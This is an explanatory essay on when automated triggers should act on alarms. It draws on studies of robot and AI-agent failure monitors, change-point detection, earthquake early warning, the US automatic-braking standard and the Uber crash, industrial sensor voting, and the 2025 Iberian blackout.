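The choice of baseline also matters. Five of the 15 combinations did better than random alarms at the same rate, but so did a monitor that the researchers had deliberately inverted, on all four of its test sets. Never intervening is a more demanding baseline. It is also more practical, since an operator can always switch a trigger off.

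Choosing thresholds to minimise cost did not make the monitors useful. In five of eight combinations of monitor and response, the chosen threshold produced no alarms on new cases. Responding to the same alarms with the milder scripted recovery instead of a reset helped more, cutting the excess cost by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. Even then, in the main tests, no monitor had a clearly lower cost than never intervening.

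Intervening did help in some tests where failures were common. On the weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a monitor that read the model's internal representations led to fewer resets per completed task than never intervening in three of six tests. The largest reduction was 0.043 resets per completed task, in a test where 34% of attempts failed. But a high failure rate does not guarantee a benefit. With the noisiest version, which failed in 58% of attempts, even a detector that caught every failure would help only if its false-alarm rate stayed below about 10%, because each false alarm discards a success that is hard to repeat.

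These results come from a simulator and depend on penalties that the researchers chose. They varied the penalty for time tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5 resets per successful attempt, and acting on the no-progress monitor still did more harm than good with OpenVLA-OFT. A more serious limit is that every failure was a timeout, with no damage or injury, so stopping early could save only time. If each failure had also done damage equivalent to 0.6 of a reset, and an alarm had always prevented that damage, the break-even formula implies that the benefits of the monitor with a 7.25% false-alarm rate would roughly equal its harms. The finding that monitors were not worth acting on therefore should not carry over to robots that work near people.

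### Interrupting AI agents

Interrupting an AI agent in the middle of a task, unlike a reset, has an unpredictable effect. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic to predict whether an agent would fail, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted probability of failure was above 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's input.

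Let r be the share of failing tasks that the intervention rescues, and d the share of succeeding tasks that it spoils. If a proportion p of tasks fail without it, the success rate changes by

pr − (1 − p)d,

which is positive when p > d/(r + d). The rule counts a rescued task and a spoiled one as equally important and ignores the cost of running the critic.

Vasudev and colleagues tested four variants of the intervention on three agents and three sets of tasks. On HotPotQA, whose questions each require several facts, the agents succeeded 57% to 70% of the time without intervention. Even with the best variant, one agent's success rate stayed the same, another's fell by about 2 percentage points, and MiniMax-M2.1's fell by about 26. On GAIA, a set of harder assistant tasks, every variant made every agent worse. The only gains, of 0.5 to 2.8 points, were on simulated household tasks, where the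 agents failed at least 84% of the time without intervention.

Changing the critic's threshold did not prevent the harm. For one agent on HotPotQA, thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9 gave success rates from 43% to 54%, against 57% with no critic. Interrupting at random, as often as the critic did, gave 49%, only slightly worse than the critic's 51% at the standard threshold. Nearly all of the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, which often made the agent abandon a right answer it was about to give. Even with perfect prediction, interrupting only the tasks that would otherwise fail would have added only 4 to 8 points, while running each task twice and always picking the better result would have added 7 to 11.

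They recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the intervention, before deploying it. In their own pilot of 50 household tasks, r was 12% and d was 56%, so the intervention should help when more than 82% of tasks fail. About 89% did, and a full test on 202 tasks found the gain of 2.8 points. However, the estimate of d rested on very few cases, because the agent completed only about five of the 50 tasks unaided. A pilot of this size can detect a loss of 26 points but can't reliably confirm a gain of 3.

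An agent may also fail a task on one run and complete it on the next with no intervention. This variation inflates both r and d but does not bias the net change. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing responses at equal numbers of attempts. Otherwise, a retry after an alarm may look useful only because it is a second attempt.

Restarting can help when it uses few resources. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a system that abandons unpromising runs and starts again. The system reduced the text the model had to process by 15% to 20%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

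The cost formula uses a single value of e, the fraction of harm that the response averts. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found that this fraction can vary greatly from state to state. They replayed household tasks from the same points with three choices: continue, hand over to an expert, or give up. Among states with a predicted failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and giving up was best in 48%, because the expert could no longer save the task. The two kinds of state had similar scores, so no threshold could separate them. Better calibration would not help, because it changes the scores without changing their order.

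When Zhang and colleagues trained the predictor to estimate the result of handing over instead of the chance of failure, the average loss compared with the best choice fell from 0.51 to 0.09. They then tested a controller trained this way on 300 new tasks, with a stronger AI model as the expert. It handed over 35% of tasks and succeeded in 45%, while a trigger based on predicted failure handed over 48% and succeeded in 37%. The advantage was small on two sets of reasoning problems, where the only intervention was to have the model check its own answer.

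### Trials, replay and cases that allow neither

A randomised trial counts everything that happens to its participants, including harms nobody thought to measure beforehand. A simulation of defibrillators built before 2012 would probably have treated pacing as almost harmless, and it took a trial to cast doubt on that assumption. But a trial measures average effects, so MADIT-RIT showed that patients did at least as well with fewer treatments without identifying which treatments were unnecessary. It could also compare only three settings, all of which allowed the device to intervene. Earlier trials had already shown that patients at risk live longer with a defibrillator than without one.

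Replay shows what each response would have done at the same moment, so it can identify the individual alarms that were worth acting on. Ordinary records cannot do this, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because they contain only the result of the action taken. Replay also takes few enough resources to test many responses, but it cannot reveal a harm that the simulator leaves out. Where both replay and a trial are possible, replay is a good way to choose a few promising settings for the trial to test on real people or machines.

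For some triggers, neither method is practical. Nobody can restore a real nuclear plant to an earlier state, and trials of rare dangers would have to be enormous. If harm occurs in 1 case in 100,000, a trial needs about 4.7 million cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that a trigger halves that rate. Operators then have to combine separate figures to compare the trigger with never intervening. They can get the false-alarm rate from a silent trial and the harm the response causes from past shutdowns, but the base rate and the harm averted remain estimates.

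The calculation can at least show how large the harm would have to be to justify a trigger. Suppose that an earthquake trigger would shut a nuclear reactor down needlessly once in 50 years and catch a real danger once in 5,000, which is 100 needless shutdowns for each useful one. Minson and colleagues put the cost of a shutdown at over $250 million, so the trigger would be worth having only if each useful shutdown averted more than $25 billion of harm. Engineers who know the plant can judge whether an earthquake could plausibly cause that much harm.

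## How long to wait before acting: automatic braking

Every threshold so far has applied to a finished score, but many dangers are still developing while the sensors measure them, so designers also have to decide when to act. Waiting provides more readings, which reduces both kinds of error, but a later response usually prevents less harm. The defibrillators in MADIT-RIT could wait 60 seconds at moderately fast heart rates without apparent harm, whereas a car about to hit something has only a second or two.

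### Adding up weak evidence

A trigger that uses only the latest reading discards the information in earlier ones. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a way of combining successive readings, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which became a standard method of detecting a change quickly.

Suppose safe readings follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the mean rises to 1 when danger begins. This is half the separation in the running example, so a single reading is weak evidence. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a reading x is x − 0.5. CUSUM adds this amount to a running total after each reading, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. On average, the amount added is −0.5 in safe conditions and 0.5 in danger. Without the reset, the total would fall far below zero during a long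 safe period, and CUSUM would then take a long time to detect a new danger.

Here is a short run with a threshold of 4, in which the danger begins at the fifth reading:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.3 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Running total | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 |

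The alarm comes at the tenth reading, the sixth since the danger began. No single reading is remarkable. The highest is 2.1, and about 2% of safe readings exceed that.

The threshold fixes both the average time between false alarms and the average delay in detecting a real danger:

| Threshold | Readings between false alarms | Readings from danger to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 |
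| 5 | 930 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 2,550 | 12.4 |

Two more readings of delay almost triple the time between false alarms. A trigger that used only the latest reading and gave one false alarm every 930 readings would take 52 readings on average to detect the danger, five times as long as CUSUM. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that no method with the same time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM, provided that the readings are independent and both bell curves are known.

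Costs can again settle the threshold. Let C0 be the cost of a false alarm, d the harm from each reading of delay, and N the average number of readings between dangers. With A readings between false alarms and an average delay of D, the cost per reading is C0/A + dD/N. Raising the threshold by a small amount s increases A by a proportion of about s and adds about 2s to D, so the gain and the loss balance when

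A = C0 × N / (2d).

If a false alarm causes 10 units of harm, each reading of delay causes 5, and danger begins once in 1,000 readings, the best trigger gives a false alarm about once in 1,000 readings. Its threshold is just above 5.

Waiting helps less with real sensors because their readings are rarely independent. A camera system that mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian in one frame will probably make the same mistake in the next, so ten frames may provide little more evidence than one.

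### Earthquakes that are still growing

Earthquake warning systems have to act while an earthquake is still growing, because large and small ones start in much the same way. In *The limits of earthquake early warning*, Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) calculated how much warning a system could give if it had no delays and always knew how large the earthquake had become. They assumed it could issue an alert halfway through the earthquake's growth to the necessary size.

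A magnitude 5 earthquake takes about a second to develop. After half a second, the system could therefore warn people up to 25 km away to expect shaking of at least 2% of gravity, which is light. To extend that warning to 100 km, the system would have to wait about four seconds, until the earthquake seems likely to reach magnitude 6.7. The strong waves travel at 3.5 km per second, so people at 100 km would still get about 25 seconds of warning.

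A user 65 km away who wants an alert only for shaking above 10% of gravity is much worse off. The system needs about 18 seconds to detect that a magnitude 8 is developing, and the waves arrive about half a second later. To get a useful warning, this user has to accept alerts for earthquakes that may stop growing before they do any damage. This strengthens the case for the low alert thresholds that Minson and colleagues recommended a year later. In a US Geological Survey summary, Meier gives slowing trains as an example of a response that causes little enough disruption to start before the final size is known. Japan's system instead extends its response in steps, alerting the districts nearest the source first and adding more distant ones if the earthquake keeps growing.

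### The last moment to brake

A car approaching a stationary object at speed v, with brakes that slow it at a rate a, needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At its current speed, it would cover that distance in v/(2a) seconds. Full braking can therefore prevent the crash only if it starts at least v/(2a) seconds before the expected impact.

The table assumes braking at 8 m/s², which is realistic on a dry road. It also assumes that a driver who swerves instead has to move 1.5 metres sideways, accelerating at 5 m/s², which takes 0.77 seconds at any speed.

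| Speed | Stopping distance | Last moment to brake | Last moment to swerve | Impact speed if braking starts 0.1 s too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 0.87 s | 0.77 s | 17 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 31 m | 1.39 s | 0.77 s | 21 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 48 m | 1.74 s | 0.77 s | 24 km/h |

At 50 km/h the car can wait until the driver has almost no chance of steering clear, so automatic braking rarely interferes with a driver who is in control. At 100 km/h it has to brake nearly a second before the driver's last chance to swerve. In that time some drivers would have changed lanes, and some of the cars ahead would have turned off the road. The sensors also have to identify the object from four times as far away, so they are more likely to mistake something harmless for an obstacle.

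Braking after the last moment still reduces the crash energy. The share that remains is the delay divided by v/(2a). At 50 km/h, a delay of 0.1 seconds leaves 12%. If harm is proportional to energy, then e, the fraction of harm that the response averts, falls linearly from 1 at the last moment to 0 at impact. With the running example's costs, braking is justified above a danger probability of 0.1 at the last moment, and above 0.2 halfway between then and impact.

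Before the last moment, waiting costs nothing as far as this collision is concerned. A car therefore has no reason to brake hard much earlier, except to allow for the time that brakes take to build up pressure and for uncertainty about the road. (If a wet road halves the braking rate, the last moment comes twice as early.)

A gentler response can start sooner. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h starts slowing at 2.4 m/s², about a quarter of gravity, 2.5 seconds before impact. Full braking can then wait 1.15 seconds instead of 0.76, so the sensors have almost 0.4 seconds more to identify what is ahead. If the object turns out to be harmless, the car has slowed by only about 10 km/h. A warning does even less harm, but it has to come earlier because the driver needs time to react. If the driver takes one second to react and then brakes fully, the warning has to come 2.74 seconds before impact.

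### The American standard

In May 2024 NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which makes automatic emergency braking compulsory on new cars and light trucks. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* gives the full requirements. The brakes must work at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent, and between 10 and 73 km/h for pedestrians. On the test track, the car must avoid touching the target in all of these situations:

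| Target | Test speed, no braking by the driver | Test speed, driver also brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car | 10–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Car moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Car ahead that brakes | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |
| Adult crossing the road | 10–60 km/h | |
| Child emerging from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | |
| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 km/h | |
| Adult walking along the road | 10–65 km/h | |

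Several of the pedestrian tests also take place in the dark.

Two more tests check for false alarms. The car drives at 80 km/h, in one test over a steel plate like those road crews use to cover trenches, and in the other between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. Some sensors have mistaken such plates for obstacles. In both tests, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (a quarter of gravity) to the driver's own braking. Consumer Reports wanted a limit of zero. NHTSA replied in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the notice that adopted the standard, that very light braking is hard to measure and unlikely to cause a crash. The gentle braking in the example above would just pass.

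The standard is far stricter about misses than about false alarms. It allows no misses in its test conditions, but a car could pass both false-alarm tests and still brake for shadows every week. An industry group objected that manufacturers could program cars to pass these particular tests. NHTSA agreed that the tests are not comprehensive but kept them as a minimum.

NHTSA also rejected a rule that would let a car pass a test by avoiding contact in five runs out of seven. Suppose a car avoids contact in 90% of runs and the runs are independent. Across ten different test conditions, it would pass every one 77% of the time under the five-out-of-seven rule, but only 35% of the time with one run each. To have a 95% chance of passing them all with one run each, it would have to avoid contact in 99.5% of runs. Manufacturers can achieve this with better sensors, but also by making the brakes start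 more readily.

### The automakers' objection

Automakers argued that a rule against any contact at these speeds would force cars to brake too early, and that false alarms would cause rear-end collisions. Honda said its systems would have to brake before they had reliably recognised an object. Toyota pointed out that no system can predict what the driver ahead intends to do, and Volkswagen pointed out that pedestrians often change course to avoid a car. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main industry group, submitted a simulation of the test in which a child emerges from behind parked cars. To avoid contact, the car had to respond within 0.35 seconds, and the Alliance said a driver following behind could not react that quickly.

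NHTSA (2024) called these claims largely speculative, because nobody had shown that false alarms would become more common or by how much. Because it lacked data, the agency assumed in its own analysis that they would be as common as in existing cars. It also estimated that the rule's benefits would be 17 to 21 times its costs, so extra false alarms were unlikely to make the costs exceed the benefits.

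The automakers are right that, with the same sensors, a car that brakes earlier will brake in more cases that would have turned out harmless. NHTSA's assumption that false alarms won't increase therefore depends on the sensors improving enough to compensate. But the rule's costs would exceed its benefits only if false alarms canceled about 94% of those benefits. The agency expects the rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year, so the extra false alarms would have to do harm comparable to about 340 deaths and 23,000 injuries a year.

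Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. This would hardly have reduced false alarms, because at 80 km/h a car that may hit the target at 10 km/h can start braking only about 0.02 seconds later than one that has to stop completely. NHTSA calculated that allowing such contact with pedestrians would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries, 34 worse ones and one more death each year. An earlier proposal from the Alliance would have made more difference, because it allowed contact with pedestrians at up to 25 km/h in tests above 30 km/h. At 60 km/h, a car could then start braking 0.86 seconds before impact instead of 1.04. NHTSA rejected the proposal because it considered hitting a pedestrian unacceptable at any speed.

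The two sides also disagreed about who should deal with false alarms. The Alliance compared them to the injuries from early airbags, which NHTSA had addressed by changing its standard. NHTSA replied that those injuries were inherent in the force of the airbag, whereas a false alarm is an engineering failure that a manufacturer can correct, if necessary through a recall. NHTSA's argument holds for a car that brakes for a steel plate, but it is less convincing when a pedestrian walks towards the road and stops at the kerb. If the sensors cannot tell in time whether the pedestrian will stop, even a well-engineered system cannot avoid misses without some false alarms.

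### The standard in late 2026

The standard is still in force, but its deadline may move. In January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked a federal appeals court in Washington to review the standard. The court suspended the case the next month while a new administration reconsidered the rule, and the case was still suspended in April 2026, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

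On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the major manufacturers' compliance deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts the proposal after public comment, although NHTSA's headline, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final. The proposal would keep the ban on contact. It also asks for data on false alarms and the risks of unexpected braking, which were missing from the dispute in 2024.

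NHTSA has become less confident in automatic braking. In 2024 it cited Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tests in which the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car at 70 km/h in every run rose from 10% to 56% in one model year. It now says that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", because 2025 model-year cars do not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that a campaign group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, called the extension "an unnecessary delay".

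### Benefits and unneeded braking

Despite the delay, 20 manufacturers now fit automatic brakes to nearly all new American vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds under a voluntary agreement, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The institute estimates that the brakes reduce crashes into the back of another vehicle by 50% and crashes with pedestrians by 25% to 27%. These benefits are large given that manufacturers designed the systems to much easier tests, in which a vehicle approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. The estimates come from cars on the road, whereas NHTSA's figure of 362 lives saved a year is a forecast for a stricter standard.

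The evidence on unneeded braking is much weaker. NHTSA accepts that false alarms happen in current cars. Manufacturers have recalled cars whose brakes could come on unexpectedly and risk a rear-end collision, and the agency has opened several defect investigations. These recalls and investigations show that the problem exists and is sometimes serious, but we can't calculate a false-alarm rate from them because they leave out unreported activations and all the safe situations in which the brakes stayed off.

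NHTSA considered making cars record data whenever automatic braking cut their speed by more than 20 km/h. Volkswagen objected that judging whether an activation was justified usually requires camera images, which most vehicles cannot store. Bosch objected that a recorder cannot show whether the system's decision was reasonable. NHTSA dropped the idea from the standard but may reconsider it in its rules on crash recorders. The expert reviews in Li Auto's shadow-mode trial suggest that manufacturers could collect better evidence themselves.

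### The Uber crash

Designers' fear of false alarms can also make a system wait too long. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h). To avoid hitting her at that speed, full braking at 8 m/s² would have had to start at least 1.26 seconds before the projected impact.

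The software had ample time but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. According to *Blind Spot*, a summary of the crash, it restarted its tracking each time it reclassified her, and so failed to recognise that she was moving into the car's path. Waiting is useful only if the system keeps the evidence it has already collected, and restarting the tracking discarded that evidence, much as setting a CUSUM total back to zero after every few readings would.

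About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected that the car was on a collision course, then held back emergency action for one second. According to the NTSB, Uber had introduced this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the system was supposed to check the hazard, and the operator could take over. Immediate full braking at 8 m/s² would have prevented the crash or reduced the impact to about 10 mph if it had begun 1.2 seconds before impact. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, braking could have removed less than a fifth of the crash energy.

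Even then the car did not brake hard, because Uber's design ruled out emergency braking when it could no longer prevent a collision, even though late braking can still make an impact less severe. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

A delay that gives a person time to act is safe only if that person is paying attention. Uber was relying on the operator to intervene, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and operator supervision as contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

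Uber later made Volvo's emergency braking available again and revised its own software. Fortune (2019) reports that, according to Uber, the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. A car traveling at 45 mph that starts braking four seconds before it would hit someone can stop in time by decelerating at only 2.5 m/s², about a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity.

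## Combining sensors: industrial and power-grid shutdowns

More readings from one sensor often repeat the same mistake, but a second sensor can supply new evidence. The designer must then decide how many sensors need readings past their thresholds before the response starts. Engineers call this method voting, and it can reduce misses, false alarms or both without changing any sensor's threshold.

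### Voting

Suppose that each sensor misses 10% of dangers and fires in 10% of safe cases, and that the sensors err independently. If either of two sensors can start the response, a danger escapes only when both miss it, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. In a safe case, both stay silent with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the false-alarm rate is 19%. If both sensors have to fire, the figures are reversed, with 19% misses and 1% false alarms. (The system can save effort by consulting the second sensor only when the first has fired, as some AI content filters do.)

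With three sensors, any two of which can start the response, a miss requires at least two sensors to miss. The probability is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

The same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of 2.8%. Changing a single sensor's threshold could not reduce both errors like this. Even when the goal is to reduce only one error, adding a second sensor raises the other by less. If the scores follow bell curves, lowering one sensor's threshold until it missed only 1% of dangers would raise its false-alarm rate to 41%, compared with 19% for one-of-two voting at the same miss rate.

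The table applies the running example's costs and base rate, under which never responding has an avoidable cost of 0.70 per case.

| Sensors that must fire | Misses | False alarms | Avoidable cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | 10% | 10% | 1.06 |
| One of two | 1% | 19% | 1.89 |
| Two of two | 19% | 1% | 0.23 |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0.30 |

Two-of-two voting misses almost a fifth of dangerous cases, but it has the lowest expected loss here because safe cases are 99 times as common. If one case in ten were dangerous, its expected loss would be 1.42, compared with 0.45 for two-of-three voting. The best voting arrangement, like the best threshold, therefore depends on the loss from each kind of error and on the base rate of danger.

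Voting discards how far each score is from its threshold. Averaging the scores of the same three sensors and applying one threshold to the average would cut both error rates to 1.3%. But a broken sensor can give an extreme reading that moves the average by any amount, whereas in a vote that sensor counts only once.

### Failure on demand and spurious trips

In a chemical plant, a safety system typically consists of sensors, a controller and valves that stop the process. Engineers describe its reliability with two figures. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system does nothing when a real danger arises. The spurious trip rate is the number of needless shutdowns in a given time. Both figures mainly measure equipment failures, because a working pressure gauge's readings usually leave little doubt.

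A broken sensor can cause a needless shutdown or prevent a necessary one. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS*, a guide to these safety instrumented systems, describes a common design in which each sensor is a switch that keeps an electrical circuit closed. The plant shuts down when the circuit opens, so a broken wire causes a spurious trip. If the switch's contacts weld together, the circuit stays closed, and the fault remains hidden until someone tests the switch or a real danger arises. Two switches in series make a one-of-two arrangement, because either can open the circuit. Two in parallel make a two-of-two arrangement, because both must open to break the circuit.

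Kenexis compares four arrangements of the same sensor. The table's last column converts Kenexis's trip rates, taken as trips per hour, into years between trips.

| Sensors that must fire | Probability of failure on demand | Average time between spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 3.3% | 25 years |
| One of two | 0.14% | 13 years |
| Two of two | 6.6% | 39,000 years |
| Two of three | 0.43% | 13,000 years |

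The formulas for single decisions do not quite give these results. If each of two sensors fails on demand 3.3% of the time, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.11% for both, but Kenexis gives 0.14%. The figures differ because hidden faults accumulate between tests. Both sensors are most likely to be broken just before a test, so they are broken together more often than the product of their average failure probabilities. If hidden faults occur at a rate λ and tests are a time τ apart, each sensor is broken for an average share λτ/2 of the time. The average chance that both are broken is (λτ)²/3, a third higher than (λτ/2)².

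Spurious trips depend on time in another way. In a two-of-two arrangement, a false signal from one sensor has no effect unless the other sensor also gives one before a technician repairs the first. If each sensor gives false signals at a rate s, the first comes at a rate 2s, and the chance that the second follows within a repair time T is about sT. The spurious trip rate is therefore

2s × sT = 2s²T.

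Kenexis's figure of 39,000 years for the average time between spurious trips is consistent with a repair time of 72 hours. If nobody noticed a broken sensor for a year, the average would fall to about 320 years.

The other parts of the system can also cause trips. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* describes a pipeline with four pressure sensors, any two of which can start a shutdown, and two valves, either of which can stop the flow. The second valve makes it more likely that the flow will stop in an emergency, but it can also close by mistake, however well the sensors work.

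IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, requires the specification of each safety function to state a maximum spurious trip rate. This limits false alarms per year rather than per case. Designers must also estimate the rate and consider it when choosing a design, although Lundteigen and Rausand note that the standard does not specify how. Suppose a plant's owners will accept a 1% probability of failure on demand and one spurious trip every 20 years from the sensors. On Kenexis's figures, one-of-two voting causes too many trips, a single sensor or two-of-two voting fails on demand too often, and only two-of-three voting meets both limits. Kenexis recommends a single sensor where one is good enough, because it is the cheapest option and the easiest to maintain.

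### Dangers of a needless shutdown

IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, classes a spurious trip as a safe failure because it normally leaves the equipment in a safe state. But OREDA, a reliability database used in the oil industry, classes it as critical because it interrupts production. That interruption can be very expensive, as it is for a nuclear reactor.

Lundteigen and Rausand list several ways a spurious trip can cause an accident, so calling one safe is misleading. Stopping and restarting a plant puts extra stress on its components, for example when hot metal cools and contracts. Hazardous events are also more likely during start-up than in steady operation. The response can also be a hazard in itself, as when a valve closes by mistake on the outlet of a separator (a vessel that divides oil, gas and water) and fluid keeps flowing in with nowhere to go.

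These hazards can change which of two designs is safer. Suppose a real danger arises once a century, a miss always causes an accident, and one restart in 1,000 causes an equally bad accident. With Kenexis's one-of-two arrangement, misses would cause about 1.4 accidents per 100,000 years and restarts after spurious trips about 7.9. With two-of-three voting, misses would cause 4.3 and spurious trips practically none. Two-of-three voting would therefore lead to fewer than half as many accidents, even though it is three times as likely to fail on demand.

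The restart risk in this example is invented, and Lundteigen and Rausand describe mechanisms but give no accident rates. Blackouts provide more concrete evidence. In February 2025, a malfunction in a protection system disconnected a high-voltage line in Chile, causing a blackout that affected over 90% of the population. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal two months later, attempts to restart the grid from local power plants failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Engineers had to bring in power from neighbouring areas instead.

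### Shared causes

The intervals of 39,000 and 13,000 years in Kenexis's comparison are believable only if the sensors fail independently. Real sensors may share a power supply, a manufacturer, a maintenance crew or a spell of bad weather. Engineers allow for this with a factor β, the share of a sensor's failures that affect all the sensors at once. Lundteigen and Rausand's formula for two-of-two voting then becomes

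2[(1 − β)s]²T + βs.

If β is 5%, the second term is far larger than the first, and the average time between spurious trips falls from 39,000 years to about 500. Two-of-three voting gives almost the same result. Shared causes also weaken protection against real dangers. If 5% of hidden faults affected both sensors, the one-of-two arrangement's probability of failure on demand would rise from 0.14% to 0.3%.

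β is hard to estimate. IEC 61508 includes a checklist for estimating it for dangerous failures, but Lundteigen and Rausand warn that the checklist may not suit spurious failures, which can have different causes. For example, a jammed actuator can stop a valve from closing but cannot make it close too early.

Voting doesn't help when every sensor correctly measures something harmless. A welding torch's flame can set off every flame detector facing it, and another detector of the same type would only add another wrong vote. A detector that measures something else, such as smoke, might not go off.

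On 4 December 2025 the US earthquake warning system, ShakeAlert, sent phones an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the alert to misleading data from five seismometers near the California border. Three had sent false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres. A fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth had picked up local noise in a town, which is common but seldom strong enough to matter.

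The apparent agreement among five stations had only three separate causes. If each cause had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present at a given moment, three independent causes would coincide with a probability of 10⁻⁹, which is a million times the 10⁻¹⁵ probability for five. The system's safeguards against false signals of this kind were not enough.

One remedy would be to count all stations on the same communications link as a single vote, but this would delay alerts for real earthquakes wherever most nearby stations share a link. USGS faces the same trade-off as it changes how the software recognises false signals, because it must also keep detection extremely fast.

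### The Iberian blackout

Voting combines several sensors into one decision, but on a power grid thousands of triggers act separately, and each response can change what the others measure. Most power plants have overvoltage protection, which disconnects them when the voltage is high enough to damage their equipment. This makes sense for a single plant, which can reconnect later with its equipment intact. On 28 April 2025, a rapid series of these disconnections blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. At least eight people may have died from related causes, such as candle fires and generator fumes.

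The disconnections spread because each one raised the voltage for the plants that remained. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains this in terms of reactive power, energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and producing it has the opposite effect. Spain's wind and solar plants usually absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, so when one disconnected, that absorption stopped and the voltage rose. The lines that had carried its electricity also became more lightly loaded. A heavily loaded line absorbs more reactive power than it produces, but a lightly loaded one may do the opposite, so the voltage rose further.

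A simple model shows how suddenly such a process can get out of control. If each disconnection causes an average of b more, one initial disconnection leads to an average total of 1/(1 − b), including itself. The total is two when b is 0.5 and ten when b is 0.9, but it has no limit once b reaches 1. The closer the voltage already is to the plants' thresholds, the higher b is.

Several things had brought the voltage closer to those thresholds. Wind and solar plants were supplying about 70% of Spain's electricity, and only ten conventional plants were actively controlling the voltage, fewer than usual. In the half hour before the blackout, power flows on the grid oscillated twice. Operators damped the oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, but this also raised the voltage by reducing the load on each line. They had also switched off some reactors, coils that absorb reactive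 power, because the oscillations had temporarily lowered the voltage. Operators had to reconnect reactors manually, and they ran out of time.

At 12:32 the oscillations had stopped and the main 400 kV grid was below 420 kV. Over the next minute, large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 MW and some smaller ones disconnected. Three groups of larger disconnections followed. The table's power figures come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation by the panel that investigated the blackout for Europe's grid operators and regulators. The voltages come from the panel's earlier factual report, as summarised by the trade magazine Modern Power Systems.

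| Time | Equipment that disconnected | Power lost | Voltage on the 400 kV grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada that connected several solar and wind plants | 355 MW | 417.9 kV |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz | 727 MW | 435.4 kV at the first substation |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces | 928 MW | Rising past 435 kV |

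By 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of the European grid. Five seconds later they had lost their last connection to France.

### Whether the settings met the rules

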